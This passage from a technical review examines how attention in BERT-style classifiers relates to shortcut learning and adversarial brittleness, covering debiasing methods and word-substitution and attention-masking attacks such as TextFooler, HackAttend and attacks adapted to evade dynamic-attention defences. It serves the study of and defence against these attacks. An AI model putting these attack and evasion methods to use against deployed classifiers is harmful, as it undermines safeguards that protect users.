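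Wang and colleagues also checked whether READ had changed the attention patterns. On PAWS, they compared the attention that [CLS] gives to tokens found in both sentences with the attention it gives to tokens found in only one. In BERT, a token found in only one sentence received 0.25 percentage points less attention on average than a shared token. In READ, it received 0.27 points more.

The shift is about half a percentage point per token. In a pair with 40 tokens, an equal share of attention would be 2.5% each, so the shift is about a fifth of a token's typical weight. A single head may also have changed more than the average. If the figure averages 12 heads and only one changed, that head shifted by about 6 points.

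It is harder to see how this shift would fix the errors. The two questions about dogs contain exactly the same words, so there is no unshared token for [CLS] to attend to. The same is true of the subject and object swaps in HANS. To classify these pairs correctly, the classifier has to work out which noun goes with which verb or adjective, and it can't do that by comparing shared and unshared tokens. Wang and colleagues measured the shift on PAWS, where READ helped least, but did not report a shift for HANS.

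### Spreading the attention of hate-speech classifiers

A hate-speech classifier can learn to treat the name of a group as evidence of hate. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) gives "As a Muslim woman, I agree" as a harmless sentence that such a classifier would flag. One cause is that people often collect the data by searching for keywords, so some identity terms appear mainly in hateful posts.

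Earlier corrections usually needed a list of identity terms. Entropy-based attention regularization (EAR) instead encourages the model to spread each token's attention over more of the sentence. It measures this spread by entropy, which is low when a token puts nearly all its attention on one token and highest when it attends to all tokens equally. With four tokens, equal weights have an entropy of 1.39, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17.

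For each layer, EAR averages the attention weights across heads, applies a second softmax to the averages, and computes the entropy for every token i:

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log aᵢⱼ

It then averages Hᵢ over the tokens to get a value Hˡ for layer l, and subtracts the sum of these values from the ordinary classification loss L_C:

L = L_C − λ Σₗ Hˡ

The number λ sets how strongly training rewards spread-out attention.

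The second softmax weakens this reward considerably, because its inputs all lie between 0 and 1. In a text of 20 tokens, the entropy is 3.00 when attention is spread equally and 2.95 when every head puts all its attention on a single token. Unless λ is large, this difference barely changes the loss.

Attanasio and colleagues tested EAR with templates such as "I hate all" and "I love all", each followed by an identity term. For each term, they measured how well the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones, where 50% is chance. On an English misogyny dataset, the average across terms rose from 71.0% with plain BERT to 80.1% with EAR. The F1 score for hateful posts on the ordinary test set also rose slightly, from 70.2% to 70.8%, so EAR didn't have the trade-off that READ had.

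A rival method that used a list of identity terms reached 78.1% on the templates, but 68.6% when Attanasio and colleagues deleted "woman" and "women" from the list. EAR's clearest practical advantage is that it doesn't need a list.

The other two datasets give weaker evidence. On Italian misogyny, the template score went from 47.3% to 48.6%, still no better than guessing. On English tweets about several groups, it rose from 69.4% to 74.3%, and weighted F1 on ordinary test tweets rose from 64.7% to 83.1%. However, 88% of those test tweets are hateful, so labelling every one as hateful would give a weighted F1 of about 82.8%. On the balanced templates, weighted F1 fell from 50.2% to 40.1%. EAR seems to have improved how the classifier ranks sentences while making it more likely to label most of them as hateful.

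Attanasio and colleagues also identified the words with the lowest attention entropy in ordinary fine-tuned BERT. Many of these words occurred almost entirely in hateful posts; for "shut", the figure was 96%. This is consistent with the idea that training concentrates attention around predictive words. But entropy measures how widely the model spreads attention across other words when it updates a word's vector. How much the classifier relies on that word also depends on how the word's information reaches [CLS].

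EAR addresses concentrated attention, but spreading attention out can also make the weights less stable, as the single-head calculation showed. The templates don't test for this because they vary the identity term and don't search for synonyms that disrupt the attention weights.

### Switching off weights instead of retraining them

In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) searched a fine-tuned BERT for parameters to set to zero, without changing the others. The search gave the most weight to correct predictions on examples that were difficult for a weak model. One of the weak models was trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples, too few to learn much beyond simple cues. This method can remove part of an attention head and keep the rest, whereas Eshuijs and colleagues switched off whole heads in GPT-2.

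The best mask raised accuracy on HANS from 62.0% to 68.7% and lowered accuracy on MNLI by 2.5 points. Retraining the whole model with a similar loss and the same weak model gave 67.1% on HANS. A search that rewarded ordinary accuracy reached 64.2%, so about a third of the gain came from removing parameters without targeting shortcuts. On PAWS, overall performance barely changed, but accuracy on non-paraphrase pairs rose from 23.4% to 28.6%.

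The search removed a larger share of parameters from the attention modules than from the feed-forward layers, and Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention heads may help encode the bias. This is weak evidence, because attention modules may contain more parameters that the model can do without. Restoring the attention parameters while leaving the others at zero would show how much of the gain depends on removing them.

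Removing one shortcut can also make another worse. Meissner and colleagues collected entailed MNLI pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis, where the negation shortcut gives the wrong answer. The mask that did best on HANS lowered accuracy on these pairs from 78.5% to 75.6%. A mask built with a different biased model, trained only on the hypotheses, raised that accuracy to 79.0% but reached only 64.3% on HANS.

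### Adding examples that break the correlation

The most direct correction is to train on pairs where the shortcut fails. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to MNLI, about 8% more data. With no change to its architecture, BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

However, the test was easy because it used the same kinds of sentences as the added examples. When McCoy and colleagues left some kinds out of training, BERT handled some of the omitted kinds well but got every entailed passive sentence wrong. Its training data still included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so it may have learned to label any passive premise "not entailment". The extra data apparently replaced one shortcut with another. On a separate set of comparisons between animals and people, the added data helped greatly with short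 sentences but only modestly with long ones.

Tu and colleagues found that a few natural counterexamples can make a large difference. They counted 727 MNLI pairs in which all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise but the premise does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably by a stricter rule. Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailed pairs from the training data, starting with those with the most overlap. After they removed 6.4%, most pretrained models were close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had little effect.

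BERT also needs longer training to learn from these pairs. Its accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Tu and colleagues trained it for longer and got 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in McCoy and colleagues' experiment. Stopping training when ordinary accuracy levels off can therefore leave a model more reliant on a shortcut than it would be after further training.

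Accuracy on PAWS is harder to improve. QQP contains 247 similar counterexamples, but BERT-base got only 36.1% of PAWS pairs right. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples of each kind, the models quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are more than twice as long and have more complex grammar. READ and the masks may have brought only small gains on PAWS because the models never learned the alternative to the shortcut, and so may have had little to use in its place.

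Counterfactually edited examples apply the same principle to individual words. An editor changes as little of a text as possible while reversing its correct label, for instance by turning "the pizza was delicious" into "the pizza was greasy". Both versions go into the training set. If "pizza" originally occurred in 80 positive and 20 negative reviews, and editors reverse all 100 without changing the word, it then occurs in 100 reviews with each label. It therefore no longer predicts the label, while "delicious" and "greasy" still do. This fits Eisenstein's distinction between words that should affect a label and words that shouldn't, but it depends on editors making that distinction correctly and varying their edits enough to avoid creating new cues.

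### Masking the words that get most attention

Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, use attention to find the words a classifier may rely on too much, then change the training loss to reduce that reliance. They first fine-tune an ordinary classifier and select as keywords the words that receive the most attention across the dataset. They then train again with two extra tasks. In one, the model fills in masked keywords from the rest of the text. In the other, it sees the keywords with much of their context masked and is trained towards giving every label the same probability.

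A classifier trained on restaurant and food reviews, for example, would become less confident when given only the word "delicious". This resembles Gardner and colleagues' strict view that no single word should determine the label, and it penalises reliance on useful words as well as spurious ones.

MASKER reduced the drop in BERT's accuracy under distribution shift, from 19.2 points to 10.9 when the model was trained on food reviews and tested on film reviews. It also helped classifiers recognise texts that belonged to none of their known categories. When the known categories were news topics and the unfamiliar texts were film-review sentences, the chance that a classifier ranked a random familiar text above a random unfamiliar one rose from 87.0% to 98.6%.

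Moon and colleagues compared ways of choosing the keywords on a set of Amazon product reviews. The same ranking measure was 80.6% without MASKER. With the fill-in task alone, it was 80.5% for random keywords, 81.3% for keywords chosen by frequency and 83.3% for keywords chosen by attention. With the low-confidence task alone, it was 82.6% for attention and 82.5% for frequency. Attention averaged over a whole dataset can thus be a useful guide to influential words, even though Tuck and Verma found attention a poor guide to the altered words in individual attacked texts.

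### Do these corrections also help against attacks?

Removing a classifier's reliance on word overlap should prevent some attacks from changing its predictions. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar and singing" and the hypothesis is "A man is singing". An attack that changes "singing" to "crooning" in the hypothesis keeps the meaning nearly the same but reduces the word overlap. A classifier that relies on overlap may then stop predicting entailment.

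The main experiments on READ, EAR and the debiasing masks do not include word-substitution attacks, and Wang and colleagues state that they studied only distribution shift. Gokhale and colleagues tested the same models under both distribution shift and attack, though with corrections that don't target attention. They trained RoBERTa on SNLI in five ways and measured its accuracy on HANS and on SNLI texts with preset edits such as synonym replacements and swapped characters. They also ran BAE, an attack that takes its substitute words from BERT, and counted how many queries it needed to fool the model.

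| Training | SNLI | HANS, mean of its three parts | Edited SNLI texts | Queries needed by BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.6 | 46.1 | 79.65 | 53.56 |
| With MNLI added | 87.8 | 50.8 | 80.00 | 54.44 |
| With edited copies added | 87.2 | 50.7 | 79.97 | 55.06 |
| With a debiasing loss | 81.8 | 51.2 | 80.07 | 54.82 |
| On the hardest 10% of examples | 62.6 | 59.6 | 64.25 | 51.13 |

The standard model's 46.1% on HANS is below the 50% that a constant answer of "entailment" would score on the full set. Gokhale and colleagues may have scored HANS differently, so the HANS scores are safe to compare only within the table.

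The debiasing loss raised the HANS score by 5 points but accuracy on edited texts by only 0.4 points, and the BAE attack needed about one more query. Keeping only the hardest examples raised the HANS score by 13.5 points and lowered accuracy on edited texts by 15.4 points. Gokhale and colleagues conclude that this kind of filtering harms robustness.

That conclusion holds for the total number of correct answers, but the filtered model was also much worse on unedited texts. Its accuracy was slightly higher with the edits than without them, which suggests that it was a weak classifier rather than an especially sensitive one. The edits lowered the debiased model's accuracy by only 1.7 points, compared with 10.0 for the standard model. Separating weakness from sensitivity would require the attack success rate, but Gokhale and colleagues report the number of queries instead.

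In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) connect attacks more directly to correlations in the data. They used LIME to find words that contributed to a classifier's mistakes and inserted those words at the start of texts it had classified correctly. In a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, adding "strain" turned 1,511 positive predictions negative. The word appears in 70 negative and 36 positive training examples. Adding "provides", which appears in 3 negative and 63 positive examples, turned 260 negative predictions positive.

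The weaker correlation had the larger effect, so counts in the training data don't fully explain these flips. DistilBERT could have learned the unpleasant meaning of "strain" in pretraining, though Bayer and colleagues call such words neutral. Some insertions may also have changed the right answer, since human accuracy fell from 88% on the original film-review sentences to 75% on the altered ones.

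Retraining on the altered texts did help against attacks of other kinds. On Adversarial GLUE, a collection of attacked texts that people have checked, accuracy rose from 32.4% to 46.0% on film reviews and from 55.1% to 78.2% on question pairs. Retraining on texts from BERT-Attack raised accuracy to 42.6% on film reviews and 61.5% on question pairs. Targeting words that had misled the classifier was somewhat more effective on film reviews and much more effective on question pairs, though accuracy on film reviews stayed below the 50% expected from guessing.

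Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, correct for synonyms instead of shortcuts. Their method, FLAT, gives each word an importance score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the word's vector by it before the classifier processes the text. In training, FLAT adds a penalty equal to the difference between the scores of a word and its substitute:

L = L_pred + γ Σᵢ |φ(xᵢ) − φ(xᵢ′)|

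L_pred is the prediction loss on original and attacked texts, φ is the importance score, xᵢ′ is the substitute for word xᵢ, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If "fantastic" has a score of 0.9 and "marvelous" has 0.4, the penalty reduces the gap between the scores, so that the classifier relies on the two synonyms more equally.

Chen and Ji report that FLAT made classifiers more robust to TextFooler and PWWS, another synonym attack, including attacks they had not used in training. BERT's clean accuracy on AG's News was 94.1% after FLAT with TextFooler examples, compared with 90.3% after ordinary training on such examples. FLAT applies its importance scores to the words before any attention layer, and it also improved the robustness of convolutional and recurrent classifiers, which have no self-attention to correct.

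## Disturbing attention and training it to be steadier

If attention is itself a source of brittleness, small disturbances to the attention weights should change a classifier's labels even when the text stays the same. Training the attention to be steadier should also make more word-substitution attacks fail. Researchers have tried both, mostly on BERT.

### Masking connections without changing the words

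*Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention* (Liong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HackAttend, which masks some of the connections between tokens without changing the text. It masks a connection by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so the attention weight becomes 0 and the other tokens share the freed weight. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, masking the first connection changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27.

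HackAttend searches for a harmful mask in three steps:

1. Switch off each layer's attention in turn, and rank the layers by how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Rank the heads within each layer in the same way.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every connection, which estimates how much masking that connection would matter.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked head, mask the 1% of connections with the largest gradients and check whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, try the next head.

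HackAttend can make up to 144 attempts per text because BERT-base has 144 heads. In one case, BERT correctly labelled "A wildly inconsistent emotional experience" as negative, but switched to positive when HackAttend masked the connection between "a" and "emotional" in one head of the second layer.

Liong and colleagues tested BERT on four datasets. Three are multiple-choice. DREAM asks questions about dialogues, HellaSwag asks how a passage continues, and ReClor tests logical reasoning. The fourth, SST-2, is the only ordinary text classification task. The table shows BERT's clean accuracy and the share of its correct answers that each kind of masking changed, both as percentages.

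| Dataset | Clean accuracy | HackAttend | Random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM | 64.7 | 98.9 | 61.7 |
| HellaSwag | 39.6 | 99.9 | 88.4 |
| ReClor | 51.8 | 100.0 | 77.9 |
| SST-2 | 93.9 | 27.4 | 0.6 |

The 98% success rate that Liong and colleagues report in their abstract, from disturbing 1% of the attention, is for the multiple-choice tasks. On SST-2, HackAttend changed just over a quarter of the correct labels, and its success rate was only 10.2% when they limited it to six layers and six heads in each.

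Word substitution does far more damage to sentiment classifiers than HackAttend does. As reported earlier, TextFooler has a success rate of about 87% on short film reviews, even though it uses only the classifier's scores and HackAttend uses gradients from inside the model. The comparison is rough, because HackAttend appears to disturb one head at a time, while a new word can change all 144 attention patterns. Still, if BERT's sentiment labels depended on a few fragile connections, HackAttend should have found them more often.

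### Why the multiple-choice answers change so easily

Random masking changed 62% to 88% of the correct multiple-choice answers, so much of HackAttend's success on these questions does not depend on choosing connections carefully. But a single random mask may rarely change an answer, because the random version gets up to 144 tries per question. If each try had an independent 0.7% chance of changing the answer, 144 tries would change about 64% of answers, close to the result on DREAM.

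BERT is also weak at these tasks. HellaSwag offers four endings, so guessing would score 25%, and BERT scored 39.6%. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky or chosen by a small margin. If it gives the four endings probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, almost any disturbance can change its answer. On SST-2, where BERT is right 94% of the time, its margins are probably much wider.

Liong and colleagues suggest instead that classifying sentiment depends on local cues such as single words, while answering multiple-choice questions depends more on attention across the text. Comparing questions and film-review sentences on which BERT had equally narrow margins would help distinguish the two explanations.

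The share of masked connections may also be larger than 1%. Liong and colleagues cut texts off at 128 tokens, so an attention pattern has at most 16,384 weights, 1% of which is 164. On ReClor, they report an average of 2,151 masked connections per disturbed pattern. Even if that number covers four patterns, one for each answer option, it is 3.3% of the weights. The larger share makes little difference to the multiple-choice results, since masking a hundredth as many connections still changed 73% to 93% of the answers. On SST-2, the smallest setting masked one connection per try and changed 6.4% of the labels.

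### Do defences against word attacks also stop masking?

If unstable attention caused the failures under word attacks, a model that resisted those attacks should also be harder to disturb by masking. Liong and colleagues report the numbers needed to test this, though they used them to evaluate defences.

One of these defences is FreeLB, a form of adversarial training. At each step, it pushes the word vectors several times in a direction that increases the loss, within a set limit, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. CreAT is another adversarial training method, and neither targets attention. Liong and colleagues' own defence, S-Attend, randomly masks attention weights in every head during training, with a probability of 10%, 20% or 50%.

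The table shows the results on ReClor in per cent. The middle columns give accuracy on texts altered by the two word-level attacks, and the last two give HackAttend's success rate. S-Attend's accuracy figures are for its best version.

| Training | Clean accuracy | TextFooler texts | BERT-Attack texts | Masking 1% | Masking 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
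| FreeLB | 50.4 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| CreAT | 49.0 | 46.6 | 48.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| S-Attend | 52.8 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 100.0 | 87.1 |

At face value, FreeLB almost eliminated the damage from word attacks but left attention just as easy to disrupt. That would be strong evidence that the two weaknesses are separate.

However, the altered texts may not have tested FreeLB fairly. Liong and colleagues describe them only as adversarially augmented test sets and never say that they reran the attacks for each model. FreeLB's loss of 0.2 points is suspiciously small for an attack run against FreeLB itself. In the table that Bouri and colleagues compiled for ART, TextFooler cuts the accuracy of a BERT classifier trained with FreeLB from 93.0% to 29.0% on IMDB.

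Texts designed to fool one model often fail against another, even one without a defence. Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, trained two models on the same Amazon product reviews and attacked one with TextFooler. Only 41% of the successful attacks also fooled the second model. If Liong and colleagues reused texts that had fooled their standard model, any retrained model would look much more robust than that one. They could have measured this effect by testing a second standard BERT, trained from a different random start, on the same texts.

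But HackAttend needs gradients from the model it attacks, so its masks were presumably generated anew for each model. The table may therefore compare old word attacks with new masks, so it can't establish that the two weaknesses are separate. It does show that FreeLB and CreAT did nothing to protect ReClor answers from masking.

S-Attend made attention slightly harder to disrupt but brought no clear advantage on altered texts. On DREAM, when HackAttend masked 0.1% of connections, S-Attend lowered the attack's success rate from 91.2% to 85.1%, while FreeLB lowered it to 88.3%. Accuracy on TextFooler texts was 54.6% for the best S-Attend model and 56.2% for FreeLB.

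For SST-2, Liong and colleagues give one example but no robust accuracy. When BERT-Attack changed "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" to "a hard examination", standard BERT switched its prediction to negative, while S-Attend still predicted positive. "Hard" is arguably less complimentary than "solid", so the example is ambiguous.

### Putting the original attention back

Shen and colleagues also ran half of the frozen-attention test described earlier. The brief search mentioned there missed their experiment. They selected altered texts that had fooled a classifier and whose tokens lined up one to one with those of the original text. They then ran each altered text through the model with the original's attention patterns in every layer.

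A fine-tuned classifier initially labelled none of these texts correctly. Restoring the attention patterns from before the attack raised its accuracy to 90.6% on texts from TextFooler, 87.3% on those from PWWS and 87.0% on those from TextBugger, an attack that mixes misspellings with word swaps. This is more direct evidence than HackAttend's that changes in attention contribute to wrong labels under word attacks.

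The evidence has some gaps. The percentages are consistent with samples as small as 32, 55 and 23 texts, and requiring matching tokens favours common substitute words. Other changes to the model also easily restore the correct labels of attacked texts. The second Amazon classifier got 59% of the TextFooler texts right without any help, and randomly setting 10% of the values inside the first classifier to zero (dropout) corrected 53%. The 90.6% should therefore be compared with a baseline of between 50% and 60% rather than 0%, although these baseline figures come from larger sets of texts.

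The original patterns might also contain information about the correct label. In Bai and colleagues' experiment with the added letters, which letter got the attention was enough to encode a review's sentiment. The patterns of a positive review could likewise push any text of the same length towards "positive". Inserting patterns from an unrelated positive review would test this.

The missing half of the experiment would keep the original words and insert the attention patterns from the attacked text. If that rarely flipped the label, most flips would need both the new attention weights and the new content, as in the three-token example.

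### Ignoring the words that get most attention

Shen and colleagues concluded that attacks mislead the attention, and designed a defence called dynamic attention that weakens it where it is strongest. The defence works while the classifier is running and needs no retraining. In each layer, it adds up the attention that every token receives across all heads. It then sets the weights on the tokens that receive the most to zero, except for special tokens such as [CLS]. The masking comes after the softmax, so the other weights stay unchanged.

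It picks a random number of tokens, between 10% and 20% of the text's length, and the number changes with each layer and run. In a 36-token review, that means three to seven tokens per layer. Without this randomness, an attacker could switch to words that receive less attention.

The table shows results for BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, on Amazon reviews. The first column is accuracy and the others are attack success rates, all in per cent. In the three direct attacks, the attacker queries the defended model itself. The last column shows how often texts that had already fooled plain BERT also fool the defended model. The information-bottleneck model adds a layer meant to keep only robust features of the text, and uses FreeLB as well.

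| Model | Clean accuracy | TextBugger, direct | TextFooler, direct | PWWS, direct | TextFooler, reused texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 93.0 | 38.1 | 47.5 | 61.3 | 100.0 |
| Dynamic attention | 93.1 | 41.9 | 52.9 | 55.3 | 33.5 |
| Dropout | 93.2 | 35.8 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| Information bottleneck | 95.1 | 39.2 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 33.5 |

Under direct attack by TextFooler, the model with dynamic attention was slightly easier to fool than plain BERT. It did slow the attack, raising the average number of queries from 379 to 651. Its clearest benefit was on the reused texts, but the information-bottleneck model, which doesn't target attention, had the same success rate there.

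Masking the most-attended tokens had mixed results on other datasets. On toxic tweets, TextFooler's success rate rose from 41.7% to 45.3%. In spam detection on Enron emails, it fell from 44.0% to 16.0%, but dropout, a form of random noise, lowered it to 14.2%. Masking therefore gave little protection beyond what random noise gave.

One advantage of dynamic attention over dropout is that its predictions vary less from run to run, so an attacker gains less by submitting the same text repeatedly. Submitting each reused Amazon text ten times raised the attacker's success rate from 33.5% to 47.5% with dynamic attention, and from 46.6% to 93.2% with dropout.

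### Attacks adapted to dynamic attention

Shen and colleagues also designed two attacks to evade their own defence. One accepted only altered texts whose most-attended tokens were nearly the same as the original's. The other accepted only texts whose attention was spread fairly evenly, so that the defence had no obvious tokens to mask.

They ran these attacks against plain BERT and then tried the successful texts on the defended model. The evenly spread texts fooled the defended model 55% of the time, compared with 34% for ordinary TextFooler texts. But the attack found such texts for only 6.9% of the reviews, compared with 47.5% for ordinary TextFooler, so the share of reviews on which the attacker fooled both models fell from about 16% to 4%.

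Both attacks add a requirement to an existing search, so they can't find more texts than that search does. A stronger attack would account for the defended model's randomness, for example by running each candidate text through the model 20 times and choosing edits by the average score, so that one lucky run has less effect on the choice.

The first adapted attack had to keep the most-attended tokens nearly the same, yet it fooled plain BERT on 29.5% of the reviews, about three-fifths of TextFooler's usual success rate. Many word swaps can therefore flip a prediction without moving attention to different words. The attention weights may still have changed in other ways, since the requirement covered only the top five tokens in each of the last six layers.

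### Training against a learned mask

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Self-Attention for Language Understanding*, went further than random masking. Their method, adversarial self-attention (ASA), trains a model together with an opponent that learns which connections to mask. The opponent adds a mask μ to the attention scores:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + μ) V

Each entry of μ is 0, which leaves a connection alone, or −∞, which removes it. In every layer, the opponent computes the mask from the current token vectors with its own query and key matrices. The training objective has three parts:

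L = L_task + D(p, p_μ) + τ‖μ‖

L_task is the ordinary loss, p and p_μ are the predictions without and with the mask, and D measures the difference between them. The last term counts the masked connections, and τ sets how heavily they are penalized. The model learns to minimize the first two terms, while the opponent learns to make D large with as few masked connections as possible. In "a smile on your face", for example, the opponent stopped "on" from attending to "smile", so the model had to use other evidence that the phrase is positive.

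ASA raised BERT's accuracy from 48.0% to 50.4% on ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote to fool language models. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two other datasets. PAWS-QQP is the set of question pairs with shared words described earlier. SMART is an adversarial training method similar to FreeLB.

| Training | PAWS-QQP | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7 | 39.7 |
| Masking the largest attention weights | 84.6 | 39.9 |
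| Random masking | 86.1 | 40.5 |
| FreeLB | 86.3 | 39.6 |
| SMART | 85.8 | 38.2 |
| ASA | 87.7 | 40.8 |

On PAWS-QQP, ASA gained 6.0 points, FreeLB 4.6 and random masking 4.4. ASA's lead over FreeLB was about as large as the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues report that FreeLB and SMART hardly changed the attention patterns. Most of the gain on PAWS-QQP therefore didn't require redirecting attention. ASA had a clearer advantage on HellaSwag, where FreeLB and SMART didn't help at all, but its gain over standard training was only about one point.

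Masking the largest attention weights was the least effective form of masking. Wu and colleagues call it harmful. It did harm performance on a third task, recognising names, but on PAWS-QQP it beat standard training by 2.9 points. Its low rank fits the earlier evidence that a large weight is a poor sign of how much a connection matters.

These results are weak evidence about word-substitution attacks, because Wu and colleagues didn't run any. All three datasets are fixed collections of difficult examples. The standard model's 81.7% on PAWS-QQP is far above the 36.1% that Tu and colleagues found for a BERT trained only on ordinary Quora pairs, which suggests that Wu and colleagues trained on PAWS examples too. If so, the PAWS-QQP scores measure how well the model learned a difficult task, not how well it coped with a distribution shift.

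ASA and HackAttend also point to different layers. ASA's opponent masked most connections in the lower layers and progressively fewer higher up. Wu and colleagues attribute this to token vectors becoming more alike in the upper layers, so that where those layers attend matters less. HackAttend succeeded most often in the last layer on the multiple-choice tasks, but no layer stood out on SST-2. Which layers are most vulnerable evidently depends on the task and on how the attention is disturbed.

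### Penalising sensitivity directly

ART is the most direct attempt to make attention steadier. Its Attention Sensitivity Tensor, mentioned earlier, is a table with four indices. The entry A[i, f, j, g] is an upper bound on how fast feature f of token i's attention output can change when feature g of token j's input vector changes. Training adds up all the entries in all the layers to get a penalty R, and minimises

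L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λR

Here L_CE is the ordinary classification loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

To see what the penalty acts on, write a[i, m] for the attention weight that token i gives token m, V[m, f] for feature f of token m's value vector, and W_V for the value matrix. The rate of change that each entry bounds is then

∂Z[i, f]/∂X[j, g] = Σₘ V[m, f] · ∂a[i, m]/∂X[j, g] + a[i, j] · W_V[g, f]

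The sum is the weight change described earlier, and the last term is the content change. ART penalises both, so the penalty can fall without attention patterns becoming steadier.

The penalty can even fall without any change in the attention patterns. The value vectors come from multiplying the token vectors by W_V, so the whole expression is proportional to the size of W_V. If training divided W_V and its constant term by 10, every entry would fall tenfold, while the queries, keys and attention weights in that layer stayed the same. If training also multiplied the matrix that follows the heads by 10, the classifier would produce exactly the same outputs as before, so it would be no more robust even though the penalty had fallen to a tenth of its old value.

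Nothing indicates that training takes exactly this route, but because it could, a smaller penalty is not enough to show that attention has become steadier. Bouri and colleagues report that in the sixth layer (counting from zero) of an image classifier, the sum of the tensor fell from 833 to 0.04. They present this as evidence of stable attention, but they don't report the same measurement for BERT or compare BERT's attention patterns before and after attacks.

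It is also unclear how closely the training follows the formula. For a 256-token text, the tensor for one head of BERT-base would have about 3.2 billion entries. Yet ART took 4.52 minutes per pass through IMDB's training reviews, compared with 4.48 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Computing every bound in the extra 0.04 minutes seems impossible, so the program presumably uses an approximation that needs much less computation.

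Bouri and colleagues also derive a radius within which a change to the word vectors should never alter the prediction, and they calculate that 93.8% of IMDB predictions are safe within a radius of 1. This isn't a guarantee, because the proof limits only how far the predicted label's score can move, and the other label's score can move too. If the scores are 2 and 1, a fall of 0.6 in the first wouldn't flip the label on its own, but it would if the second rose by 0.6 at the same time.

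### How ART compares with other defences

ART's results under attack are strong. The table gives the IMDB accuracy, in per cent, that Bouri and colleagues report. FreeLB++ is a stronger version of FreeLB, and SMAAT is another adversarial training method. DSRM trains for a shift in the data without generating attacked texts. Text-CRS adds random noise to the text and combines the predictions for many noisy copies. None of these four methods targets attention.

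| Method | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.0 | 21.7 | 22.9 |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| DSRM | 93.4 | 56.3 | 54.1 | 67.2 |
| SMAAT | 92.2 | 77.9 | 60.8 | – |
| Text-CRS | 91.5 | 84.4 | – | – |
| ART | 91.9 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 78.3 |

ART raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack by 75 points, and Text-CRS raised it by 74. Bouri and colleagues attacked 1,000 reviews, so the 0.9-point difference could be due to chance. SMAAT's gain was about 90% of ART's. Evidently, a classifier can become much more robust to TextFooler without a penalty on attention sensitivity. Text-CRS and SMAAT may make attention steadier as a side effect, but nobody appears to have measured this.

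ART has a clearer lead elsewhere, beating SMAAT by 12.1 points under BERT-Attack. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, plain BERT's accuracy was 5.8% under TextFooler, 3.5% under BERT-Attack and 10.9% under TextBugger. ART reached 64.5%, 43.4% and 42.3%. The best of the other methods reached 27.6%, 21.4% and 37.1%, but that comparison excludes SMAAT and Text-CRS, the methods closest to ART on IMDB.

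One set of results raises doubts about the IMDB figures. When Bouri and colleagues varied λ, ART's clean accuracy on IMDB was between 99.6% and 99.9% at eight of the nine settings. At the ninth, λ = 0.2, it matched the 91.9% that ART scored in their main comparison, where no method exceeded 93.5%. Bouri and colleagues don't explain the jump. Accuracy that high could mean that the test included reviews the model had seen in training. If so, the robust accuracies at those eight settings, all above 81%, would be unreliable too. The QNLI results don't have this problem, since clean accuracy stayed between 90.3% and 90.7%.

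Bouri and colleagues also didn't adapt any attack to ART. They used standard versions of the three attacks, which could change up to 40% of a text's tokens. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them, without using gradients. Bouri and colleagues mistakenly say that it ranks words by gradients, and suggest that ART works well against it because ART limits gradients.

ART could still interfere with that ranking by making the classifier's scores respond less to single deletions. TextFooler might then start with the wrong words and fail on texts where a better search would succeed. An attacker could avoid this problem by taking the ranking from an ordinary BERT, or by using an attack that doesn't depend on ranking words one at a time. A large fall in ART's accuracy under such attacks would mean that part of its apparent robustness came from a weak search.

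Training one model with a penalty on only the weight term of the derivative, and another with a penalty on only the content term, could test whether steadier attention causes the gain. The first model's value matrix would have to stay at a fixed scale, because shrinking the values also shrinks the weight term. If the first model resisted attacks nearly as well as full ART and the second did not, that would support the idea that unstable attention weights are a separate source of brittleness.

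## Causes of brittleness that do not depend on attention

If unstable attention were the main source of brittleness, networks without self-attention should withstand word substitution better than BERT. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to attack two such networks, a convolutional network (CNN) and an LSTM. The CNN applies learned filters to runs of three, four or five neighbouring words, and the LSTM is a recurrent network like the BiLSTMs described earlier. Both started from GloVe vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context.

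The table shows accuracy before and after the attack, with the share of words changed in brackets, all in per cent.

| Dataset | CNN | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7) |
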